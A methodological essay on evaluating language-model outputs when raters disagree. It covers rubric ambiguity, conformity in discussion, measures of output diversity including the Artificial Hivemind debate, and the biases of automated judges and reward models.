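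A vague rubric may also explain part of the disagreement among the three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They agreed least about whether AI responses set proper boundaries (intraclass correlation 0.087). One psychiatrist gave 92% of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, while another gave mostly higher scores. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist reported giving high scores only when a response reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

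The psychiatrists may have disagreed because they interpreted an ambiguous rubric differently. The rubric describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor, avoids diagnosis and has no disclaimer fits half of each description. The paper instead treats the disagreement as a conflict of values that no rubric could settle.

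To test this, raters could record separately whether each response has a disclaimer, makes a diagnosis and recommends professional care. If the psychiatrists agreed on these facts, any remaining disagreement would be about how much a disclaimer matters, which is closer to a difference in values. The psychiatrists also lacked context. In an interview, one described having to imagine who would receive each response, and realised that colleagues might imagine someone else.

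### Rewriting the instructions

If unclear instructions cause raters to disagree, clearer instructions should reduce the disagreement. To test whether the undefined word "best" split the votes on the condolence notes, a researcher could show the same two notes to two new groups of forty, asking one group which note would comfort the colleague more and the other which is better written. The raters would be new and randomly assigned, so that no one repeats or deliberately changes an earlier answer. If A wins 34 to 6 on comfort and B wins 33 to 7 on writing, the word "best" probably caused much of the original split. If both groups still split evenly, this ambiguity was not the main cause.

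Higher agreement does not prove that the new instructions are better. Raters told to "choose the shorter note" would agree almost perfectly, but their choices would not show which note people want. The new wording has to match the question the study was designed to answer.

If agreement stays low, raters may not be following the instructions. Berlin and Swanda gave people and language models the same long definitions of harmful content (the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines). When judging non-violent crime, three people did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. The researchers also examined 91 cases, across the categories they tested, in which most people disagreed with most models. Some annotators had filed a conversation under a neighbouring category. Others had reacted to superficial signs of harm, such as a death threat with no identifiable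 target, without applying the written rules. Pairs with a clear winner under the new wording can be used to check whether raters are following it.

### Discussion and the risk of conformity

When raters discuss a disagreement, they sometimes discover its cause. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two lawyers marked which paragraphs of government documents a legal privilege might protect, and they disagreed on 75 of 447. When they talked, they found that many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points for officials, and that the law had not settled whether the privilege covers these. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians discussed passages they had scored more than one point apart for severity. They resolved most of the differences, and the researchers updated the rubric where the discussions revealed cases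 it did not cover. For the few passages still in dispute, the researchers kept both scores and used the average.

But people may also agree because one of them gives way. The two lawyers ended in complete agreement even though the law was unsettled, and one of them changed position in 60 of the 75 cases. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two political scientists also resolved every disagreement. In 140 cases, only one of them had seen a link between two claims, and they usually adopted the reading of the one who had used the coding scheme longer. That person may have understood the scheme better, or the other may have deferred to experience, and we can't tell which from the final labels.

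In the study of psychiatrists, the raters had a 90-minute session to practise and compare ratings before they started. The paper raises the same concern, arguing that longer training might have produced group conformity instead of independent professional judgement. Conversely, raters who still disagree after a discussion may not have irreconcilable tastes, because the discussion may have gone badly. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), which tests separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement, notes that a discussion's success can depend on whether participants know how to argue well and whether the group is compatible.

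After raters discuss their disagreements, having them judge new items independently is a better test of the discussion than counting the disputes they resolved. For *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked the accuracy of plain-language summaries of medical studies. Clearer instructions raised their agreement, but they still disagreed about how the summaries described patients and outcomes. The researchers then asked them to discuss their largest disagreements and reach a consensus. Afterwards, the evaluators independently rated 15 documents they had not discussed, and agreed significantly more than on all 75 documents with two ratings. Memorising joint decisions could not alone explain this result, although the 15 documents may have been easier. The evaluators may also have picked up a shared habit, which would carry over to new documents as readily as a better understanding of the task.

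The researcher could separate the two by asking the raters who took part in the discussion to write down the rule they arrived at, then giving it to newcomers. If the newcomers agree with one another on new pairs as often as the original raters do, the written rule explains the improvement. If only the original raters agree, they may be relying on habits that the rule leaves out, or deferring to one another. Either way, the researcher should keep the votes from before the discussion. If half of the forty raters wanted a prayer and later agreed to prefer secular notes, the earlier votes are a better guide to what other people would choose.

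## Whether the outputs themselves differ

Researchers can't tell from votes alone whether the outputs differ, so they have to measure diversity in the texts themselves. Four copies of the same note could split the votes 11, 10, 10 and 9, just as four different notes could. If a rater chose note A "because it offers a prayer", a researcher can read the notes and check whether only A does.

### Counting votes and counting ideas

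The *effective number* turns a set of shares into a count. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. Four equal shares give an effective number of 4, and a single share of 100% gives 1. The votes 11, 10, 10 and 9 give 3.99, so they are spread almost evenly across the four outputs.

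That figure describes the votes. To count the ideas, a researcher has to group the outputs by idea and apply the formula again. If three of the notes offer only sympathy and the fourth offers to take over some of the colleague's work, the shares are 75% and 25%, and the formula gives 1.75.

| | Effective number for the votes | Effective number for the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one note; votes 11, 10, 10, 9 | 3.99 | 1 |
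| Three notes with one idea, one with another; votes 11, 10, 10, 9 | 3.99 | 1.75 |
| Four notes with different ideas; votes 11, 10, 10, 9 | 3.99 | 4 |
| Four notes with different ideas; votes 37, 1, 1, 1 | 1.42 | 4 |

An effective number of about 2 can mean that two ideas are equally common, or that one idea appears in 87% of the outputs and thirteen others appear in 1% each. A study should therefore also report the most common idea's share. Four outputs with one idea each can't contain more than four ideas, so comparisons between models are only fair if each model supplies the same number of outputs.

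### What measures of the texts miss

Most large studies of output diversity use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

Embeddings capture meaning only roughly. For the 90 pairs of outputs that annotators rated in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the ratings for meaning. Comparing the outputs sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.606. The correlation with the ratings for form was only 0.140, which is not significant. Whether both outputs used lists strongly influenced how similar people found their form but had little effect on the embeddings. One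 pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, yet annotators rated its similarity 2 out of 5 overall and 1 out of 5 for form.

The differences a comparison detects also depend on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model trained to represent meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With one trained to represent style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models. The language models' essays therefore varied about as much in meaning as the people's did, but far less in style.

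One of the 22 measures in their software, the Vendi score, applies the effective-number formula to the similarities between outputs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a score of this kind as the effective number of distinct modes. This number can differ from the number of ideas. Four notes expressing four different ideas would score about 2.2 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7.

Clustering algorithms group outputs whose embeddings are close together. The groups may mix different ideas, because the algorithm can only use the information in the embeddings. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared clustering with a method that groups claims only if they mean the same thing. Clustering left fewer claims wrongly ungrouped (0.4% versus 13.8%), but an automated judge found its groups less coherent.

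A person or a language model can instead read each output and label its main idea. Anyone can check the labels against the text. But the labels leave out wording and tone, and the number of distinct ideas depends on how finely the labeller divides them. For example, "offers to cook" and "offers to cover shifts" could be two ideas, or both could be labelled "offers practical help".

Labels can make one set of answers look richer than another, even when embeddings show that its answers are more alike. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model-written answer mentioned four themes, compared with one in the typical human answer, though the model-written answers were also longer, which left more room for themes. The model-written answers were more similar to one another,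 with an average embedding similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers.

A study of preferences needs to measure what raters care about. Two notes may have nearly the same embedding even though only one contains a prayer. If raters mention prayer in their reasons, recording whether each note contains one is more useful than any general score.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for a motto or a birthday message. When they asked people to check a sample of 100 prompts from their collection, most of the three people who saw each one agreed that it was open-ended in 89% of cases. (They also collected human ratings of some of the outputs.)

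Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 language models answer each prompt 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Their main paper covers 25 of these models. The researchers measured cosine similarity with an OpenAI embedding model and treated values above 0.8 as a sign of repetition.

Outputs were similar both within and between models. The average similarity over all pairs of a model's 50 outputs to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt combinations. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The baseline, measured on outputs to unrelated prompts, was only 0.1 to 0.2.

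They also pooled the outputs of the 25 models for each prompt and picked the 50 most similar ones. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 might have come from one if each model had its own distinctive answers. Some outputs were identical. For example, two Qwen models wrote the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The paper's most striking example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the 1,250 outputs seemed to form just two clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

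Rewording the prompts made little difference. In a further test with 42 models, the average similarity was 0.821 between outputs to the same prompt and 0.781 between outputs to a prompt and its paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method intended to increase variety, but much of the similarity remained. They concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

### A baseline from the same prompt

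Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and objected mainly to its baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two answers to "Write a metaphor about time" share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Any writers who stick to the subject, human or not, would therefore look repetitive against this baseline.

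A better baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this baseline from the original outputs of 43 of the models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and by having a language model label the ideas for 15 prompts.

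| | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (from labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (from clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

So a similarity above 0.8 does not show that two answers express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well similarity predicts a shared idea. A pair of answers with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

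Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of output pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with the sampling method meant to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains.

This remaining gap is hard to interpret. The 61.2% includes pairs that express the same idea, so it would exceed the baseline whenever some answers repeat an idea, as people's answers surely would too. The two figures also may not be comparable, because the 61.2% seems to come from a chart of average similarity for each prompt, not of individual pairs. But the new baseline could be too high. It consists entirely of model outputs, so if all the models share a style, that would raise the baseline and hide some of the similarity in question.

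The finding that eight models contribute to the 50 most similar outputs also lacks a baseline. If all 25 models' outputs were completely mixed, a random draw of 50 would include about 22 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers with different styles.

### One river and many rarer metaphors

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 50 answers to the time prompt from each of 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. They found one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones rather than two clusters. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%. In the shared outputs from the original study, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

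The two-dimensional plot made the outputs look simpler than they were. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Using all the dimensions, one clustering algorithm produced 4 to 23 clusters per topic and another produced 22 to 41. These counts vary too much to establish how many ideas there are, but they do not support the claim that there are exactly two.

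Much of the variety in metaphors came from answers that offered several to choose from. There were 132 of these among the 750 answers, and they came from only five models. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 overall but 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% of which used the river. A user who asks for one metaphor will therefore usually get the river. The rarer metaphors matter mainly because they show that the models can produce alternatives without retraining.

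Answers about time were also unusually repetitive. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the main idea of each answer on twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature.

They then tried to increase variety by telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the answers they could classify, and one embedding measure of how many directions the answers varied in nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the increase was not significant. More answers were also impossible to classify, so the labels may have missed some new ideas.

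### What the two studies have established

Jiang and colleagues showed that models often give answers with very similar embeddings, sometimes in the same words. The re-analysis confirms the basic measurement, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model in the new data. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that much of this similarity could come from answering the same prompt, and that the description of two clusters was wrong. They did not show, or claim to show, that the answers are diverse.

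Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation and that their study does not establish what causes the similarity.

Neither study shows whether the models' answers are more alike than people's answers to the same prompts would be. People asked for a metaphor about time may also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

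Whether models produce less varied work than people seems to depend on the task and the measure. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), language models wrote metaphors while playing people with the same backgrounds as a group of human writers. The most varied set of model metaphors was 75.3% as diverse as the human writers' own. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's. But the essays that Su and colleagues compared were about equally diverse in meaning.

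### Why one output per model is not enough

Each condolence note came from a different model, and each model might have written something else on another try. If note A offers a prayer and note B does not, that difference alone does not show that A's model is more religious.

Suppose two models are identical and each offers a prayer in 30% of its notes. With one note from each, there is a 42% chance that exactly one contains a prayer. Raters who want a prayer would then favour the model that offered it, even though the models are identical. Asking more raters about the same two notes would make this mistake look more certain.

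A researcher who has several outputs from each model can compare the differences within each model to the differences between models. In the table, two models write equal numbers of notes, and a pair of notes counts as different if only one offers a prayer.

| Chance that two notes differ | Both models offer a prayer half the time | One model offers a prayer 90% of the time, the other 10% |
|---|---|---|
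| Notes from the same model | 50% | 18% |
| Notes from different models | 50% | 82% |
| Notes drawn at random from both models | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the same in both cases, so pooling the notes hides whether the models differ. In the first case, each model writes both kinds of note, so a second model adds no variety. In the second, a user who sees notes from only one model will rarely see the kind the other model usually writes. Filling in the first row requires more than one note from each model.

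In Schaeffer and colleagues' data on twelve topics, about 56% of the spread in the embeddings came from variation within models and 44% from differences between them. So if a study took one answer from each of these models, more than half of the spread among those answers would come from random sampling.

The number of outputs needed depends on the question. If a model offers a prayer in 30% of its notes, a sample of ten notes will include between one and five with a prayer about 92% of the time, which is a wide range. A sample of fifty will usually include between 9 and 21. For a preference study, spreading the raters over several notes from each model is better than having them all judge the same note.

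*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* applied this approach to 18 models and 279 prompts, with at least 30 outputs per model for each prompt. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between outputs from the same model and 0.176 between outputs from different models. The models differed far more on a measure of opening phrases, where the distances were 0.068 within models and 0.324 between them.

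The paper also scales these distances against random pairs of outputs. On this scale, the models look more alike in their embeddings than on any of the other 24 measures. But most random pairs answer different prompts, the same problem Schaeffer and colleagues found in the original baseline. Without scaling, outputs from different models were still about 74% further apart than outputs from the same model.

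Fifteen of the models came from five families with releases in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so changes could be tracked over time. Distances between outputs from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and shrank on 17. Distances between outputs from different models changed on 21 and grew on 14. So a newer model's outputs tended to be more like each other, but they did not generally become more like those of other models. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, so embedding similarity alone would have suggested that models were becoming more alike. The cause of these changes is unclear because the models also varied in size and architecture from year to year.

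### Comparing the texts with the choices

Measures of the texts are more informative when combined with repeated votes. The table assumes that votes on the two outputs split about evenly, and it counts choices as stable if the repeat rate is well above the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

| | Stable choices | Unstable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs | Raters care about a small difference, or follow a habit | Raters probably find the outputs interchangeable |
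| Different outputs | Raters probably have opposed tastes | Raters see the difference but don't mind which they get, or are torn |

Careless raters can make unstable choices whether the outputs are similar or different, so a study still needs pairs with a clear winner to detect them. No natural line separates similar outputs from different ones. One reasonable approach is to compare a pair with other outputs to the same prompt, then check separately for any feature that raters mention.

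Raters can make stable choices between very similar outputs. Suppose notes A and B are identical except that A refers to the father's death and B says that he "passed away". Their embeddings would be almost the same, but some people dislike the euphemism and others find the plain word harsh. If 36 of 40 raters repeat their choice when shown the pair again, the researcher should look for a detail that the similarity score doesn't reflect. A habit such as always choosing the longer note could produce the same result.

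*Similar outputs, unstable choices.* Output A reads "I was so sorry to hear about your father" and output B reads "I'm very sorry to hear that your father has died". The raters split 20 to 20, and about half of them switch when they see the pair again. If they usually pick the better output in pairs with a clear winner, either note will do. The result does not show that people have the same tastes in condolence notes, because these two notes differ so little.

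Suppose note A offers a prayer, note B is secular, and 36 of 40 raters repeat their original choice a week later. Stable choices between different outputs are the best evidence of opposed tastes, and a developer might offer both kinds of note. Asking raters for their reasons is still useful, because a lasting difference in how they read the prompt would produce the same pattern.

*Different outputs, unstable choices.* A offers to take over some of the colleague's work, while B shares a fond memory of the father. Any measure of content would separate the two, but half of the raters switch their choice. They may think both are kind and not mind which one they send, or they may be torn between practical help and warmth. Separate buttons for "tie" and "cannot compare" would help to distinguish these cases. If the raters don't mind, a model could vary its notes this way without disappointing them,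 even though the votes give no reason to prefer either version.

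## How automated judges behave when outputs are equally good

Automated judges are fast, so a researcher could collect forty verdicts on condolence notes A and B in a few minutes. The strength of this evidence depends on where the verdicts came from, so even if 36 of them favoured A, the case that A is better might be weaker than it looks.

### Why forty verdicts are not forty raters

If all forty verdicts come from one model, they measure *sampling noise*, the random variation between a model's verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose the model picks A in 55% of its runs. Over 101 runs, A wins a majority about 84% of the time, but the extra runs only make one model's slight preference easier to detect. A researcher can also turn sampling off, so the model always gives its most probable verdict. The vote is then 40 to 0, even if the two verdicts were almost equally probable.

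Verdicts from different models are more informative, but developers often train models on similar data, so the models may make the same errors. If the verdicts of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Judges with a shared position habit, like the three in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, could agree unanimously about two copies of the same note.

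Forty human raters recruited at random also represent a population, such as the people who might use the model being evaluated, but forty judge models don't. For example, the share of judge models that prefer a prayer in a condolence note is not an estimate of the share of users who want one.

### How often judges agree with themselves

Repeated runs show how consistent a judge's verdicts are. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models as judges, three times each, on the same items with the same prompt. The tasks included deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, and choosing the better of two MT-Bench conversations or calling a tie. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's three runs.

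| Judge | Consistency of summaries | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. If it always gave the same verdict on some pairs and chose between the two conversations at random with equal probability on the rest, the first group would be just under half of the pairs.

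A judge should change its verdict more often when two outputs are close in quality, so low self-agreement need not mean that the judge is poor. The conversation pairs may have been closer in quality. In Sunkavalli's study, where the essays varied widely in quality, the judges' repeated scores differed little. A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether the judge changes its verdict mainly on pairs that people also find hard to separate.

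Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend taking a majority vote over several runs, which raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy without sampling was only 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, and for each model the gap was no larger than the standard deviation between runs, which is weak support for their conclusion that turning sampling off hurts performance. A better reason to keep sampling on is that it shows how close the judge's decision was.

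Scores for single outputs are unstable too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judges score each output ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale, producing many ties. Llama 70B gave both outputs the same score in about 42% of pairs on a five-point scale and about 27% on a ten-point scale. Since a finer scale removed so many ties, a tie in such scores is weak evidence that the outputs are equally good.

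Girrbach and colleagues replace the single score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each. This removes the randomness and nearly all ties. The average often predicts preferences better than the single score, but their tests covered only pairs with a clear preference. If two equally good notes scored 8.02 and 8.01, the first would win even though it is no better.

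### Swapping the order

In an order-swap test, the judge compares outputs A and B twice, once in each order. If it picks A both times, its choice does not depend on position. If it picks whichever output comes first both times, its preference between them is too weak to outweigh its position bias.

With repeated runs, a researcher can estimate both. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the judge picks A when A comes first, and p₂ the share when A comes second. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the preference for A and the bias towards the first position add up in log-odds, then

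preference = (log-odds of p₁ + log-odds of p₂) / 2

position bias = (log-odds of p₁ − log-odds of p₂) / 2

Suppose the judge picks A in 77% of runs when A comes first and in 31% when it comes second. In log-odds, its preference for A is 0.2 and its bias toward the first position is 1.0. Without the bias, the judge would pick A about 55% of the time, so it rates the notes nearly equal.

A single swap is cruder, because the result depends on the size of the judge's position bias. A strongly biased judge will reverse its verdict even on notes that differ a good deal in quality. A judge with no position bias may never reverse, even on equally good notes, because it always picks the longer one. A study can measure the bias directly with pairs of identical notes. It can also include pairs with a clear winner, where a reversal would show that the bias can hide real differences in quality.

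### Judges rarely call a tie

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with users' votes on 5,103 pairs of answers from models that search the web. Users called 20.5% of the pairs a tie between good answers and 11.4% a tie between bad ones, while GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25%. The published counts imply that it called a tie on about 9% of the pairs that users had tied and 2% of the others. GPT-4.1 was therefore more likely to call a tie when users did, but it still picked a winner in most of the pairs they found equal.

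The prompt probably contributed, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two good answers with different content would not meet that description. A fairer test would define a tie as "neither answer is better for this user" and give human evaluators the same definition.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked at how often a judge names a winner on pairs where several raters had voted.

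| How raters voted | Judge names a winner (MultiPref) | Judge names a winner (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better output | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with a significant preference for each output | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named fewer winners when most raters saw a tie, so its verdicts partly reflected their indifference. But when raters had strong preferences in both directions, it named a winner as often as when they agreed. A single rater with their own taste would behave the same way, so it is a mistake to treat the judge's verdict as what people in general prefer.

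The judge also tended to favor the same type of response. When raters disagreed about a pair in which one output complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant output 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.94 for those that asked the user to clarify. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that clarifying questions are bad, although some users want them.

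### Reward models on pairs that divide raters

A standard reward model gives each output one score, r. In the Bradley–Terry version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If raters split evenly, the two outputs should get equal scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they trained often gave clearly different scores. One model, trained to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale, scored the outputs 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. Among diverging pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite outputs, the gap was 1.34. It was still 0.86 when most raters had called a tie.

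Some of these results look worse than they are. The researchers always subtracted the lower score from the higher, so random error alone produces a positive gap. Raters also split unevenly on many of the diverging pairs. If three of four raters prefer A, a model that predicts a 75% preference for A is right.

A harder test is whether a small gap between a model's two scores can identify the diverging pairs. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5, and single-score models reached only 0.40 to 0.49.

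Zhang and colleagues then trained *distributional* reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each output. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and treats a pair as divisive if the means are close compared with the standard deviations. It reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices as accurately as the best single-score model they trained. Another version predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, and treats an output as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely. It reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but predicted raters' choices slightly less accurately.

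These results are modest, since an AUROC of 0.648 means that the model ranks a diverging pair below an agreed one about a third of the time. The approach still suits equally good outputs because it can represent two situations that a single score would conflate. When the means are close, small variances suggest that nearly everyone finds the notes about equal, while large variances suggest that people feel strongly but disagree. The AUROC test did not measure whether the models separate these two cases.

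### Twenty-five ratings for every output

Jiang and colleagues collected unusually many human ratings for Infinity-Chat, the set of open-ended prompts behind *Artificial Hivemind*. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people scored each of 15 outputs from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 scores. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people also compared each of 10 pairs of outputs, for a total of 12,500 choices. With so many ratings per item, researchers can see whether people split evenly or mostly agree.

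Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each output, the scores of six reward models, and the ratings of four automated judges, including versions of GPT-4o and Prometheus. All three kinds of automated score correlated less well with the human averages on outputs of similar quality and on outputs where raters disagreed. In one breakdown, the correlation for GPT-4o's overall rating fell from 0.24 on the full set to below 0.1 on the narrowest subsets.

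They conclude that these models are less well calibrated to people on such outputs. But restriction of range would lower the correlations even if the models were equally accurate everywhere. If r is the correlation on the full set and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the human averages to a fraction u of its former value, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

To find individual outputs of similar quality, the researchers removed those with outlying ratings. The strictest filter dropped anything more than half an interquartile range above or below the middle half of the ratings. If the average ratings were normally distributed, this filter would keep 82% of the outputs and reduce the standard deviation of their ratings by 31%. That smaller spread would lower a correlation of 0.40 to 0.29, and one of 0.24 to 0.17, even with no change in the judge, so a much larger fall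 would need another explanation.

Selecting for disagreement also tends to narrow the range of average ratings, because ratings can spread evenly over all five points only if their average is 3. The smallest of these subsets, the top 2% of 750 outputs, contains only 15 outputs, and a correlation based on 15 outputs has a standard error of nearly 0.3.

A human control would help. The researchers could correlate each of the 25 raters' scores with the average of the other 24. If the human correlation falls as steeply as the judge's on the same subsets, the judge has no special weakness there. They could also fit a line that predicts human averages from the judge's scores on the full set, then check whether its errors are larger in the subsets. Range restriction alone would leave the typical error about the same or smaller.

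Even a correlation of zero would not show that a judge mishandles equally good outputs. A judge that scored them 8.01, 8.00 and 7.99 in no meaningful order would be doing well. Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give very different scores to outputs that people like equally, and the way to test that is to measure the spread of those scores. (The paper is also inconsistent about its statistic. The figure captions call it Spearman's correlation, which uses ranks, while the text calls it Pearson's, which uses the scores themselves.)

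### Do models disagree where people do?

The judges above date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more consistent or declare more ties. A more recent test had more favourable results, though on a different task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three PhD students label texts from 14 political science studies, 100 from each. Five of the models came out in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each label was a yes or no answer to a question with a written rule, such as whether a text concerns gun control.

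If p is the share of models that answer "yes", the paper measures their disagreement as 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that the students labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that they did not. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. A value of 0.25 corresponds to roughly two dissenting models out of 13, so the models were usually far from evenly split even where the students disagreed.

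These results do not contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because one judge's confident verdict on a divisive pair does not show whether other models would have chosen differently.

Disagreement among models is a reasonable way to choose which texts people should check for ambiguity, but it is too unreliable to replace that check. The published agreement rates imply that the students disagreed on about 19% of texts in the seven more reliable studies. If the averages above hold for the pooled texts, these texts account for about 44% of all the disagreement among models. The other 56% is on texts that the students labelled unanimously. Some of those may also be ambiguous, since three people will often agree by chance on a text that would divide a larger group.

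The paper also tested the signal on 165 crowd workers. Their disagreement was 0.14 higher on the texts that most divided the models than on those that least divided them, and 0.10 higher on texts that split the students than on those that did not. The larger gap for models doesn't show that they are the better guide, because the researchers had used the models to pick the ten most and ten least contested texts in each study.

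Unclear rules caused part of the shared disagreement. When the researchers clarified the rule for one study, agreement among the students (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. Two older, smaller models agreed less, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise dropping models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

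No rule determines the right condolence note, and disagreement among models could mislead in either direction. Thirteen models might all prefer the secular note while people split evenly, or the models might split over two notes when people have no preference. Infinity-Chat's pairs would allow a direct test of whether disagreement among several current models predicts an even split among the 25 raters. The test should treat ties separately, because models might detect that two outputs are close without detecting that people feel strongly about them.

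### How many raters is a judge worth?

A judge that agrees with people 60% of the time may be as good as a person if people agree with each other 59% of the time. To account for this, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose measuring a judge's *rater equivalence*, which is the size of the smallest panel of people that predicts another person's answer as well as the judge does.

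To calculate a judge's rater equivalence, a researcher needs several human votes on each item. One vote serves as the answer to predict. The researcher combines one, then two, then more of the remaining votes into a prediction, averages the accuracy over many such draws, and plots it against panel size. The rater equivalence is the panel size at which this curve reaches the judge's accuracy on the same held-out votes.

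Suppose that on each pair of outputs, 80% of raters prefer the same one, and the judge agrees with a randomly chosen rater 71% of the time. The researcher then adds an equal number of pairs on which raters split evenly.

| Agreement with a new rater | 80–20 pairs only | Half 80–20, half even |
|---|---|---|
| One or two raters | 68% | 59% |
| Majority of three raters | 73.8% | 61.9% |
| Judge | 71% | 60.5% |
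| Rater equivalence of the judge | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The judge's raw agreement falls by more than ten points, but its rater equivalence stays the same because the human raters do worse too. Rater equivalence therefore suits studies with many equally good outputs. However, if raters split evenly on every pair, all panels reach 50% agreement and rater equivalence cannot rank judges.

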